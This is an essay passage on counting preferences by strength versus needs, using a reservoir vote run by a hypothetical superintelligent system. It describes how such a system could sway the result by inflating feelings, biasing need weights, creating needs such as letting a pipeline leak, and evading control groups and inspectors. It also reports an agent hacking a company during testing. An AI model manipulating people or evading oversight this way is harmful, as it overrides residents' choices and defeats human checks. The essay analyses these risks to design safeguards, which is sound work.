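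Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people form them in response to their circumstances, typically by scaling down their desires to what seems possible. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains Jon Elster's 1983 version using the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox doesn't do this deliberately; he escapes the pain of wanting something out of reach by no longer wanting it. Elster's idea concerns only this process, not whether grapes are good for foxes. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum are more concerned with people who have learned from deprivation to deny themselves, according to *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, an article about young people who rejected higher education. They would therefore consider what people have reason to value as well as what they do value.

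In the reservoir example, suppose that ten of the forty opponents live in the valley and would lose their homes. If they gave up hope and their intensity fell from 4 to 0, the other thirty would contribute 30 × 4 = 120 points, and the vote would be tied. A system that wanted the dam might cause this by convincing the ten that it was inevitable. Under a needs-based count, each of them would keep the full weight of a person about to lose a home. Cohen similarly argues that egalitarians would give Dickens's Tiny Tim, who is cheerful but disabled, a wheelchair without first asking how unhappy he was.

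But some people are right to adapt their preferences to their circumstances. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that what people themselves think of their adaptation distinguishes these from the rest. A farmer who has thought hard about moving to town and is glad to go has not fooled himself as the fox did about the grapes. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, notes that few commentators would give adaptive preferences no weight at all. A needs-based count could accommodate the farmer by recording that he needs somewhere to live and letting him decide whether to live in the valley.

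### How the list decides the reservoir vote

This method requires a list of needs and a weight for each. *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares several lists. David Braybrooke derives his from what people require to act as citizens, parents, householders and workers. It includes education, companionship and recreation. Len Doyal and Ian Gough start from physical health and the mental ability to make choices. Their more detailed list includes clean water and protective housing, but not recreation.

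That difference can decide whether the valley is flooded. Suppose the sixty supporters would get more reliable water in dry summers, and the thirty opponents who live elsewhere would lose a place to walk. Let losing a home have a weight of 10, unreliable water a weight of 2, and losing a place to walk a weight of 1.

| Home | Water | Recreation | Total for flooding | Total for saving | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
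| 10 | 2 | 1 | 120 | 130 | Saving |
| 10 | 2 | Not listed | 120 | 100 | Flooding |
| 15 | 2 | Not listed | 120 | 150 | Saving |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 180 | 130 | Flooding |

David Wiggins's account, also in the encyclopedia, gives some guidance on the weights. He asks how bad the harm would be if a need went unmet, and whether something else could meet it. The walkers could probably find another valley, so their loss should count for little. The ten households would also lose less if the council built them equally good homes nearby, though they would still lose something if they farmed the land. A pipeline might meet the supporters' need without a dam. Asking about substitutes could therefore do more to settle the dispute than adjusting the weights.

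Designers must also decide whether residents still choose which side their weight supports. If residents do choose, persuading those in the valley becomes tempting. In the first row of the table, getting one valley resident to switch moves 10 points from saving to flooding and reverses the result, whereas under a head count eleven people would have to switch to save the valley. Designers could remove the incentive to persuade residents by counting the loss of a home against flooding whatever its owner says, but the system would then be acting on its estimate of people's interests instead of deferring to their choices.

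The designers also don't have to add up the needs. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an essay on choosing between charities, describes a method based on contractualism, a moral theory associated with Scanlon. The method compares individual people's claims one pair at a time. Someone with a much stronger claim than anybody else should get help, although a large group may prevail if each member's claim is nearly as strong. A home at 10 outweighs unreliable water at 2, so the valley would not be flooded however many people supported the dam. A system trying to get the dam built would have to bring many supporters' needs close to 10, which is much harder than raising sixty people from 2 to just over 2.17.

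### Influence over the list

The system may influence whoever writes the list. It might advise the committee, supply the research on droughts, or persuade the public that walking in the hills is a luxury. In the first row of the table, raising the weight of water from 2 to 2.2 would give flooding 132 points and reverse the result. That is a 10% change to one number, whereas reversing the raw sum of intensities required changing how strongly sixty people cared by a third. A biased weight would also affect every later decision about water.

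However, the list is easier to protect than people's feelings. It is public, so anyone can see when a weight changes and ask why. The designers can set it before they know which disputes it will affect, and require a large majority to amend it. Inspectors can also check much of the evidence. They can count the houses on a valley floor, for example, but can't see how much the owners care. These protections are weaker if the inspectors also rely on the system to tell them how likely the wells are to fail.

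Critics object that any such list of needs is paternalistic. The encyclopedia gives James Griffin's example of scholars who would rather extend their library than get exercise equipment. The equipment serves a need, their health, while the library serves only a well-informed desire, but Griffin thinks it would be odd to insist on the equipment. Braybrooke, Doyal and Gough would let people in need take part in deciding what they need. That answers some of the criticism, but the system could then try to persuade those people too.

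### Making people need the reservoir

The hardest influence to exclude is a change in people's circumstances. The encyclopedia lists central heating, refrigeration and internet access as things people once only wanted and now widely regard as needs. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, holds that needing something means the expected quality of one's life depends on it in a certain way. A system that managed the economy could create such a dependence by encouraging farmers to plant thirstier crops, approving new housing in the driest part of the town, or letting the old pipeline leak. The supporters would then really need the reservoir, and an honest inspector would confirm it.

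The incentive comes from how a needs-based count measures a claim. One method in the encyclopedia uses the gap between what someone has and what would fully meet their need. A woman who needs 2,000 kilocalories a day and gets 1,500 has a claim to 500. If someone takes away another 250, her claim rises to 750. In the valley, if the leaking pipeline raised each supporter's weight from 2 to 3, flooding would win by 180 points to 130. The supporters would be worse off without the reservoir, but no better off with it than before.

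Creating needs, for example by cutting off people's water, may do more harm than stirring up their feelings. A system could also create needs by changing people's desires. In Harry Frankfurt's account, people can need things because of desires they can't get rid of, such as addictions, so a system could create a need by making people dependent on something. Counting only needs that don't arise from desires would prevent this, but it would also exclude needs that come from existing addictions.

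Designers could measure everyone's needs as they stood before the system acted, but that would penalize residents who had since lost their water through no fault of their own. It would be better to separate the need from the option that would meet it. The dam's supporters need water, and repairing the pipeline would provide it. If the system had to reverse the damage it caused before proposing anything else, letting the pipeline leak would no longer help it get a dam. This works for pipes because neglect leaves a record and someone can repair them. It works less well for a town that has grown up over twenty years, when each approval had a good reason at the time and nobody can send the residents away.

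### Religious duties and other unlisted concerns

A needs-based count can also override people who care intensely about something that isn't on the list. Suppose the thirty opponents who live elsewhere have ancestors buried in the valley and believe they have a duty to keep the graves undisturbed. If the list contains only housing and water, their duty counts for nothing, and flooding the valley wins by 120 points to 100.

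Cohen doubts that the obvious remedy, adding religion, would keep the standard objective. Scanlon accepts that religious concerns have a special urgency, and suggests that this is because religion "or something like it" is central to everyone's life. Cohen asks how the other things must resemble religion. If they resemble it by mattering enormously to the person, the standard is subjective again, and he can't see any other relevant resemblance that would apply to every normal person.

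Cohen would let some unchosen convictions count, because people often don't choose their religion, just as they don't choose their first language. He sees nothing strange in a believer asking for public help with worship that happens to be expensive. But if a religion required a monument precisely because it was costly, he thinks the believer would lose the claim to help, since the believer wouldn't want to be free of the burden. In the valley, some families might be satisfied if the graves were moved respectfully, while others might believe that no one may ever move them.

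Designers could list the general need to practise one's religion and let each community say what that requires. But each community's answer would depend on its beliefs, which the system could influence. If it persuaded the thirty that their duty was stricter than they had thought, it would increase the weight given to their needs, much as it could have by strengthening their feelings.

### A floor of needs, with intensity counting above it

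A mixed scheme can use both needs and felt intensity. Needs set a floor, so the system can't choose an option that leaves anyone without something on the list. It chooses among the remaining options by intensity. This would rule out flooding the valley unless the ten households got new homes. If they did, the system would save the valley on the original count of 160 points to 120, and the thirty could defend the graves without proving that they needed them. The system could still reverse that result by raising supporters' intensity above 2.67, but nobody would end up homeless because of it. Caps or vote budgets could limit the system's influence above the floor.

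The floor can't settle the choice when every option breaches it. If the wells ran dry and the ten had nowhere to build new homes, building the dam would leave the ten without homes, and not building it would leave the supporters without drinking water. The system would then have to look for another option or weigh the needs against each other.

In another scheme, needs set the weights, and intensity can adjust each weight by at most 20% in either direction. If one side's total need is more than 1.5 times the other's (1.2 ÷ 0.8), that side wins whatever anyone feels. With the weights in the first row of the table, the totals are 130 and 120, so feelings can still decide the result. If losing a home counted for 16 instead of 10, the totals would be 190 and 120, and saving the valley would win by 152 to 144 even if every opponent stopped caring and every supporter cared as much as possible.

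This scheme resists influence better than the floor does when one side's needs are much greater. But it gives no weight to people whose concerns aren't on the list, because 20% of zero is zero. The designers could give everybody a small starting weight, or use the floor instead and accept more influence.

They would still have to decide how high to set the floor. A floor that guaranteed only food, water and shelter would leave most decisions to feelings that the system can change. If the floor also guaranteed recreation, it could rule out the dam whenever the walkers had nowhere else to go, and the valley's future would depend on whoever had decided to include recreation.

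## Limiting and checking the system's influence on people

If the weights depend at all on how strongly people feel, the system has some ability to shift the weights by changing those feelings. Designers could therefore try to limit its influence by giving it rules about how it may affect people and setting up the consultation so that someone can find out if it breaks those rules.

### What counts as manipulation

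In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulating someone as trying to move their beliefs, desires or emotions away from certain ideals. Beliefs should fit the evidence, for example, and fear should be in proportion to danger. This definition therefore covers attempts to change how strongly people feel. If a supporter of the reservoir knows that her well has a 5% chance of failing, a system that tried to make her far more frightened than that risk warrants would be manipulating her, even though she believed nothing false.

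The ideals in Noggle's account are the influencer's own, so someone who sincerely thinks you ought to be terrified doesn't manipulate you by terrifying you. That is a sensible way to distinguish sincere influencers from dishonest ones, but it doesn't help the residents, who could lose the valley because of either kind. The account also requires an attempt, so it leaves out a system that mentions drought first in every summary out of habit.

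Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation in *Online Manipulation* (2019) as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Persuasion openly offers reasons and coercion openly removes acceptable choices, but manipulation works because its target doesn't notice it. Critics reply that some manipulation happens in plain sight. Suppose a neighbour sighs over her dying garden whenever an opponent of the dam walks past. He may know she is trying to make him feel guilty and still give in.

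The two accounts can disagree about the same message. Suppose the system secretly works out which photograph of a dry riverbed will affect each resident most, and the photographs leave people exactly as worried as they should be. Susser and colleagues would object to the secret targeting, while Noggle's account might not count it as manipulation. A rule that only prohibited manipulation would not settle whether the system may do this.

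### Five tests of acceptable influence

More specific tests are easier to apply. The most basic is truthfulness, which rules out false warnings, but a system can still greatly change how much people care by carefully selecting true facts. A test of balance would require it to give each resident the main considerations on both sides. Someone then has to decide what balance means. If nine in ten hydrologists expect the wells to fail, giving the tenth equal space would mislead people.

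Even a balanced leaflet can affect the two sides unequally. Suppose opponents have heard all the arguments before and supporters haven't, so the leaflet raises opponents' intensity by 0.1 and supporters' by 0.8. Flooding then wins, with 168 points (60 × 2.8) to 164 (40 × 4.1). Nobody has done anything wrong, and the supporters may have learned something from the leaflet.

The third test is whether the system would be willing to reveal how it is influencing someone. This catches most secret targeting, such as sending alarming messages only to the residents who are easiest to alarm. It misses influence that works even on people who know about it. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to choose end-of-life care on a form with one option already selected. Telling them about this default and its purpose didn't significantly weaken its effect.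 The prosecutor who doubled his convictions with a carefully designed test would also pass the third test, because the judge knew exactly how the prosecutor's test worked.

The fourth test, prior consent, would allow the system to change how much people care if they had agreed to it. Under this test, a trainer could nag a tired user who had asked for it, but not one who hadn't. But people usually consent to a process without knowing how it will affect them. A resident who agreed to weekly briefings about the reservoir may not have consented to becoming so worried about it that she can't sleep.

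The fifth test is whether people endorse the change afterwards. It catches a temporary panic, since a supporter who has calmed down can say she wishes she hadn't voted while panicked. But like Kanwal and Tran's reflective endorsement, it fails if the system can also shape her later view. Asking her after several months without contact with the system would help, though her answer might come too late to stop the dam.

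Consent and endorsement have another weakness in a weighted count, because both come only from the person whose feelings changed. If sixty supporters ask the system to make them care more, and are glad of it for the rest of their lives, the forty opponents still lose the valley. A person can reasonably consent to changes in her own feelings, but here those feelings also determine how much say her neighbours have. The opponents would need to agree too, at least to the general rules about who may receive what kind of message.

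In *The Value Change Problem* (2023), Nora Ammann judges a change in someone's values by its process instead of its result. She proposes that the change is more legitimate the more that person determined it. An inspector could apply this by checking whether residents could question what they heard, look for other sources, and stop the conversation without losing anything. These conditions are harder to fake than endorsement because an inspector can observe them while the change is happening. But self-determination comes in degrees, and it is unclear how much of it anyone has in a conversation with something far more intelligent. Ammann also warns against AI systems preventing legitimate change, so stopping all influence wouldn't satisfy her.

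### Changing preferences through discussion

Deliberative democrats go further and think that people's preferences ought to change before anyone counts them. Jon Elster's *The Market and the Forum* (1986) sets out this view and several objections to it. A market can take a shopper's wishes as they are because her choices mainly affect her, but political choices affect everyone, and the wishes behind them may be selfish, badly informed or resigned. In a public debate, people have to give reasons that others could accept. "My family's graves are there" might be such a reason, but "I care about this at 4 out of 10" isn't. On this view, some changes in how strongly people care are the purpose of politics, and a system that prevented them to keep its data clean would do harm.

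The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to find out what people would think after a good discussion. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them briefing materials that advocates of different views have checked, and bring them together in small groups with trained moderators. Participants question experts who hold competing views, then answer the same questionnaire again in private. They don't have to reach agreement, which reduces the pressure to conform.

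*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin et al., 2021) reports one of these polls. In 2019, more than 500 registered American voters spent a long weekend near Dallas discussing five issues, while a control group answered the same questions without taking part. The share of participating Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats' support for a $15 federal minimum wage fell from about 83% to 59%. Many of the largest changes were among people who had started at the extremes, so deliberation seems to have weakened strong preferences as well as changing which side people took. A follow-up study found that the participants and the control group voted differently about a year later, whereas the effects of a single chatbot conversation had mostly faded within months.

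Discussion may also make a vote harder to rig. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean compared how people ranked options before and after several deliberative polls. Afterwards, more people ranked the options as if these lay along a single line, such as from no dam to a small dam to a large one. If everyone ranks options that way, majority preferences can't form a cycle, and the order of the votes matters much less.

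Some people doubt that discussion improves preferences. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), Lynn Sanders argues that confident and privileged speakers tend to dominate, and that others take them more seriously whatever they say. Cass Sunstein found that groups of like-minded people often move towards extremes when they talk. Fishkin's mixed groups and moderators are meant to prevent both problems, and the results suggest that they often do. But people ran those discussions, and if a superintelligence wrote the briefing materials, chose the experts and moderated the groups, the poll results would reflect the system's influence as well as the participants' judgement.

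### What AI developers' rules cover

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, defines manipulation as influencing someone's beliefs or actions "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Claude may offer evidence and arguments, and may appeal to emotions when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or create false impressions through selective emphasis. Anthropic also gives Claude a version of the disclosure test, which treats it as a warning sign if Claude wouldn't be comfortable revealing how it is influencing someone or expects that the person would be upset to find out.

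This definition doesn't mention how strongly people want things, but it would still cover some attempts to inflate a weighted count, because giving a higher number in a survey is an action. The permission for emotional appeals leaves a larger gap. The system could send everyone the same vivid and accurate account of the last drought, which might raise supporters' intensity above 2.67. Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on political questions, and to remember that nudging people towards its own views could have an outsized effect because it talks to so many of them. But manipulation isn't on Anthropic's short list of things Claude must never do, so the model has to use judgement in most cases. The document also covers only general-access models, and a system that ran a country's consultations might well be specialised.

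OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its rules for its models, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* groups them under five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The models should also answer questions objectively by default. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but a model must not infer this wish from what it thinks someone wants to hear, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, users who have described themselves as committed Democrats should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision unless they explicitly ask for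 a partisan view. A system that followed this rule couldn't tell supporters only about the wells and opponents only about the new houses.

The new version also limits appeals to what users might later endorse. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that lets a model help users reflect on what they might regret, but forbids it to treat its prediction of their eventual decision as one they have already made. So the system couldn't justify alarming supporters by predicting that they would later thank it. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's "red-line" principles are unchanged. In the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), these include a commitment not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also promises never to use its own instructions to make ChatGPT less objective on purpose. Such a promise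 addresses the case of an owner who sells concrete, as long as the owner keeps it.

Customers can also use the system to influence people. Anthropic has separate rules for them, and Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that the version in force from 12 November 2026 drops a blanket ban on personalised voter targeting but still forbids deceptive targeting. A campaign for the dam could apparently use Claude to write each supporter an honest message about the wells in her street.

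All these rules describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI concedes that its current models don't fully follow the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. Neither company wrote its rules for a system that adds up how strongly people care. The rules would restrict what such a system told residents, but they give little guidance on whether to ask residents what they would pay or what they would accept, or whether to put the hospital on the same ballot.

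### Separating the people who inform, ask and decide

A consultation could rely less on the system's good behaviour if separate bodies informed residents, asked what they wanted, and worked out the result. The body that informed residents wouldn't see any answers until the end, so it couldn't test which messages moved people most or find out that supporters were close to 2.67 and needed only a little more persuasion.

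The body that asked the questions would publish the wording, the menu of options and the voting rule before anyone answered. Medical researchers similarly register their plans before a trial so that they can't choose the analysis that gives the result they want. But a fixed menu can't include a good idea that someone has halfway through, such as repairing the pipeline. Designers could allow new options if both sides agreed, or restart the consultation with the longer menu.

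Separating the briefing, the questioning and the interpretation of the answers achieves little if one superintelligence does all three. Even copies that never communicated would have the same habits, so a tendency to put dangers first could affect all three jobs. People would need to keep doing at least some of the work themselves. Asking a fixed question and adding up the answers are the easiest parts to keep, since neither requires much expertise about dams.

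It is harder to inform people without the system. One solution is equal advocacy, which gives each side an equally capable AI advocate and equal time to talk to every resident. This works well against selective facts, because the opponents' advocate would tell supporters about the pipeline that the other advocate had left out. However, equal advocacy could still change the result without either advocate cheating. If both advocates raise intensity by the same amount, the larger side benefits, and flooding wins once that increase exceeds 2 points.

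### Returning to a head count

If inspectors find that the system has influenced how strongly people care, they could cancel the effect by counting everyone's preference equally, regardless of strength. But more people favor flooding than oppose it, so a system that wanted the dam could deliberately get caught influencing people, and it would get the dam when the inspectors switched to an equal count.

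The fallback therefore shouldn't favour the side that gained from the influence. Inspectors could postpone the decision and ask people again after the effects had faded, although delay would benefit a system that preferred the status quo. They could also use a rule that protects minorities without measuring how strongly people care. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proposes several such rules, in which people rank the options and state which ones they find acceptable.

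Under one of these rules, the disapproval veto core, a group can block an option if none of its members finds it acceptable and they all prefer a large enough share of the menu to it. That share must be larger than 1 minus the group's share of the population. The forty opponents are 40% of the population, so they would have to prefer more than 60% of the menu to flooding. When the only alternative is saving the valley, they prefer half the menu, so they can't block flooding and the result is the same as in a head count.

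Suppose there is also a third option, a new pipeline that would leave the valley dry and improve the water supply. The opponents rank flooding last, the supporters rank doing nothing last, and everyone ranks the pipeline second. The opponents prefer two-thirds of the menu to flooding, so they can block it if they all find it unacceptable. The supporters can block doing nothing in the same way, which leaves only the pipeline. To stop the opponents' veto, a system would have to persuade seven of them to accept flooding. The remaining 33 could block it only if they preferred more than 67% of the menu to it, and they prefer only two-thirds.

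This result would stay the same however much more strongly supporters came to care. Intensity still matters in one way, since an opponent who comes to object less strongly may begin to find flooding acceptable. The rule also gives power to whoever decides which options are listed, because the forty have no veto if the third option is left out.

### Finding influence with a control group

Inspectors can also measure the system's influence by keeping its messages from some people. Suppose 100,000 people face the reservoir decision in the same proportions, with 60,000 supporters at an average intensity of 2 and 40,000 opponents at an average of 4. Before the system sends any messages, officials draw 10% of the population by lot and make sure those people receive none. This gives a control group of about 6,000 supporters and 4,000 opponents. After the campaign, officials ask everyone the same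 question.

Suppose the unexposed supporters still average 2.0, with a standard deviation of 1.5, which describes how much individuals differ from that average. The standard error, which describes how far the average itself is likely to be off by chance, is

1.5 ÷ √6,000 ≈ 0.02

So without the messages, the average for all supporters would very probably have been between 1.96 and 2.04. If the exposed supporters average 2.7, the gap is more than thirty times its standard error, which is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

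Among the 90,000 exposed people, flooding wins by 54,000 × 2.7 = 145,800 points to 36,000 × 4 = 144,000. Officials can correct for the influence by assigning every supporter the average intensity of supporters in the control group. Flooding then loses by 60,000 × 2.0 = 120,000 points to 40,000 × 4 = 160,000, and the valley is not flooded, as would have happened without the campaign. Officials should also assign opponents the average intensity of opponents in the control group, in case the system has influenced them too.

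Leaving people out of the campaign already reduces its effect a little. If officials simply added up everyone's answers, flooding would get 145,800 + 12,000 = 157,800 points and narrowly lose. But flooding would have won if the messages had raised the exposed supporters to even 2.75, so the correction is still needed.

The method works much better in large populations. A control group of 1,000 people would give a standard error of about 0.06 for supporters, which is small compared with a gap of 0.7. In the original valley of 100 residents, a tenth of the supporters is six people and the standard error is about 0.6, so officials couldn't tell whether a gap of 0.7 came from the campaign or from chance in who was drawn for the control group.

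Comparing only supporters can also mislead officials if people change sides. An opponent who is persuaded may become a lukewarm supporter and lower the supporters' average strength of feeling, even though support for flooding has grown. Comparing everyone, with support counted as positive and opposition as negative, is safer. The unexposed group averages 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, which favours saving the valley. The exposed group averages 0.6 × 2.7 − 0.4 × 4 = +0.02, which favours flooding it.

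The main advantage of a control group is that officials can detect the system's influence without understanding how it worked. If the system slanted four details of its messages, and each looked harmless to a reviewer, the difference between the groups would still show their combined effect. But a control group reveals only influence that reaches just one of the groups. If the system wrote the survey question, the wording would affect both groups and create no difference between them, so officials would have to vary the question as well.

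### What a control group can miss

Exposed and unexposed people talk to one another, so the campaign can also affect people who never saw it. If the unexposed supporters picked up half of the campaign's effect, they would average 2.35. Officials would still notice the gap between the two groups, and flooding would get 141,000 points after the correction, too few to win. But if a stronger campaign raised exposed supporters to 4.2 and a third of its effect reached the unexposed supporters, they would average about 2.73, and flooding would win even after the correction.

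Officials could reduce this leakage by withholding the messages from whole towns. Suppose the population lives in 100 towns of 1,000 people, and ten towns receive nothing. People in the same town tend to have similar views, so the precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of towns. If the towns' averages for supporters have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error for the ten is about 0.5 ÷ √10 = 0.16. A gap of 0.7 would still be detectable, but one of 0.2 would not. It would also be hard to justify leaving ten towns without useful information for long.

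The test can detect influence, but it can't show whether that influence was legitimate. If the wells really are failing, the exposed supporters may average 2.7 because they know this and the others don't. Using 2.0 for everyone would then base the decision on the views of people who don't know about the wells. A third group could help show whether the influence was legitimate. Officials could invite 600 people, including about 360 supporters, to a deliberative poll run by people without the system. If the supporters there also ended up near 2.7, the system's messages probably had much the same effect as good information. If they ended up near 2.1, the messages must have done more than inform people. With 360 supporters, the standard error is about 0.08, small enough to distinguish these results. This comparison still assumes that the people running the poll know the relevant facts, including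 any that only the system has discovered.

The most serious limit is that a superintelligence may be better at evading checks than people are at designing them. It could influence everyone before officials drew the lots, work out who was in the control group and reach them through friends, or change water prices instead of sending messages. AI systems already get around restrictions. According to CNA, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing.

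Officials could make the draw and the count harder to manipulate by drawing the lots in public, choosing the date at random, and counting paper forms by hand. These measures would not help if the system had already persuaded the officials that a control group was unnecessary.
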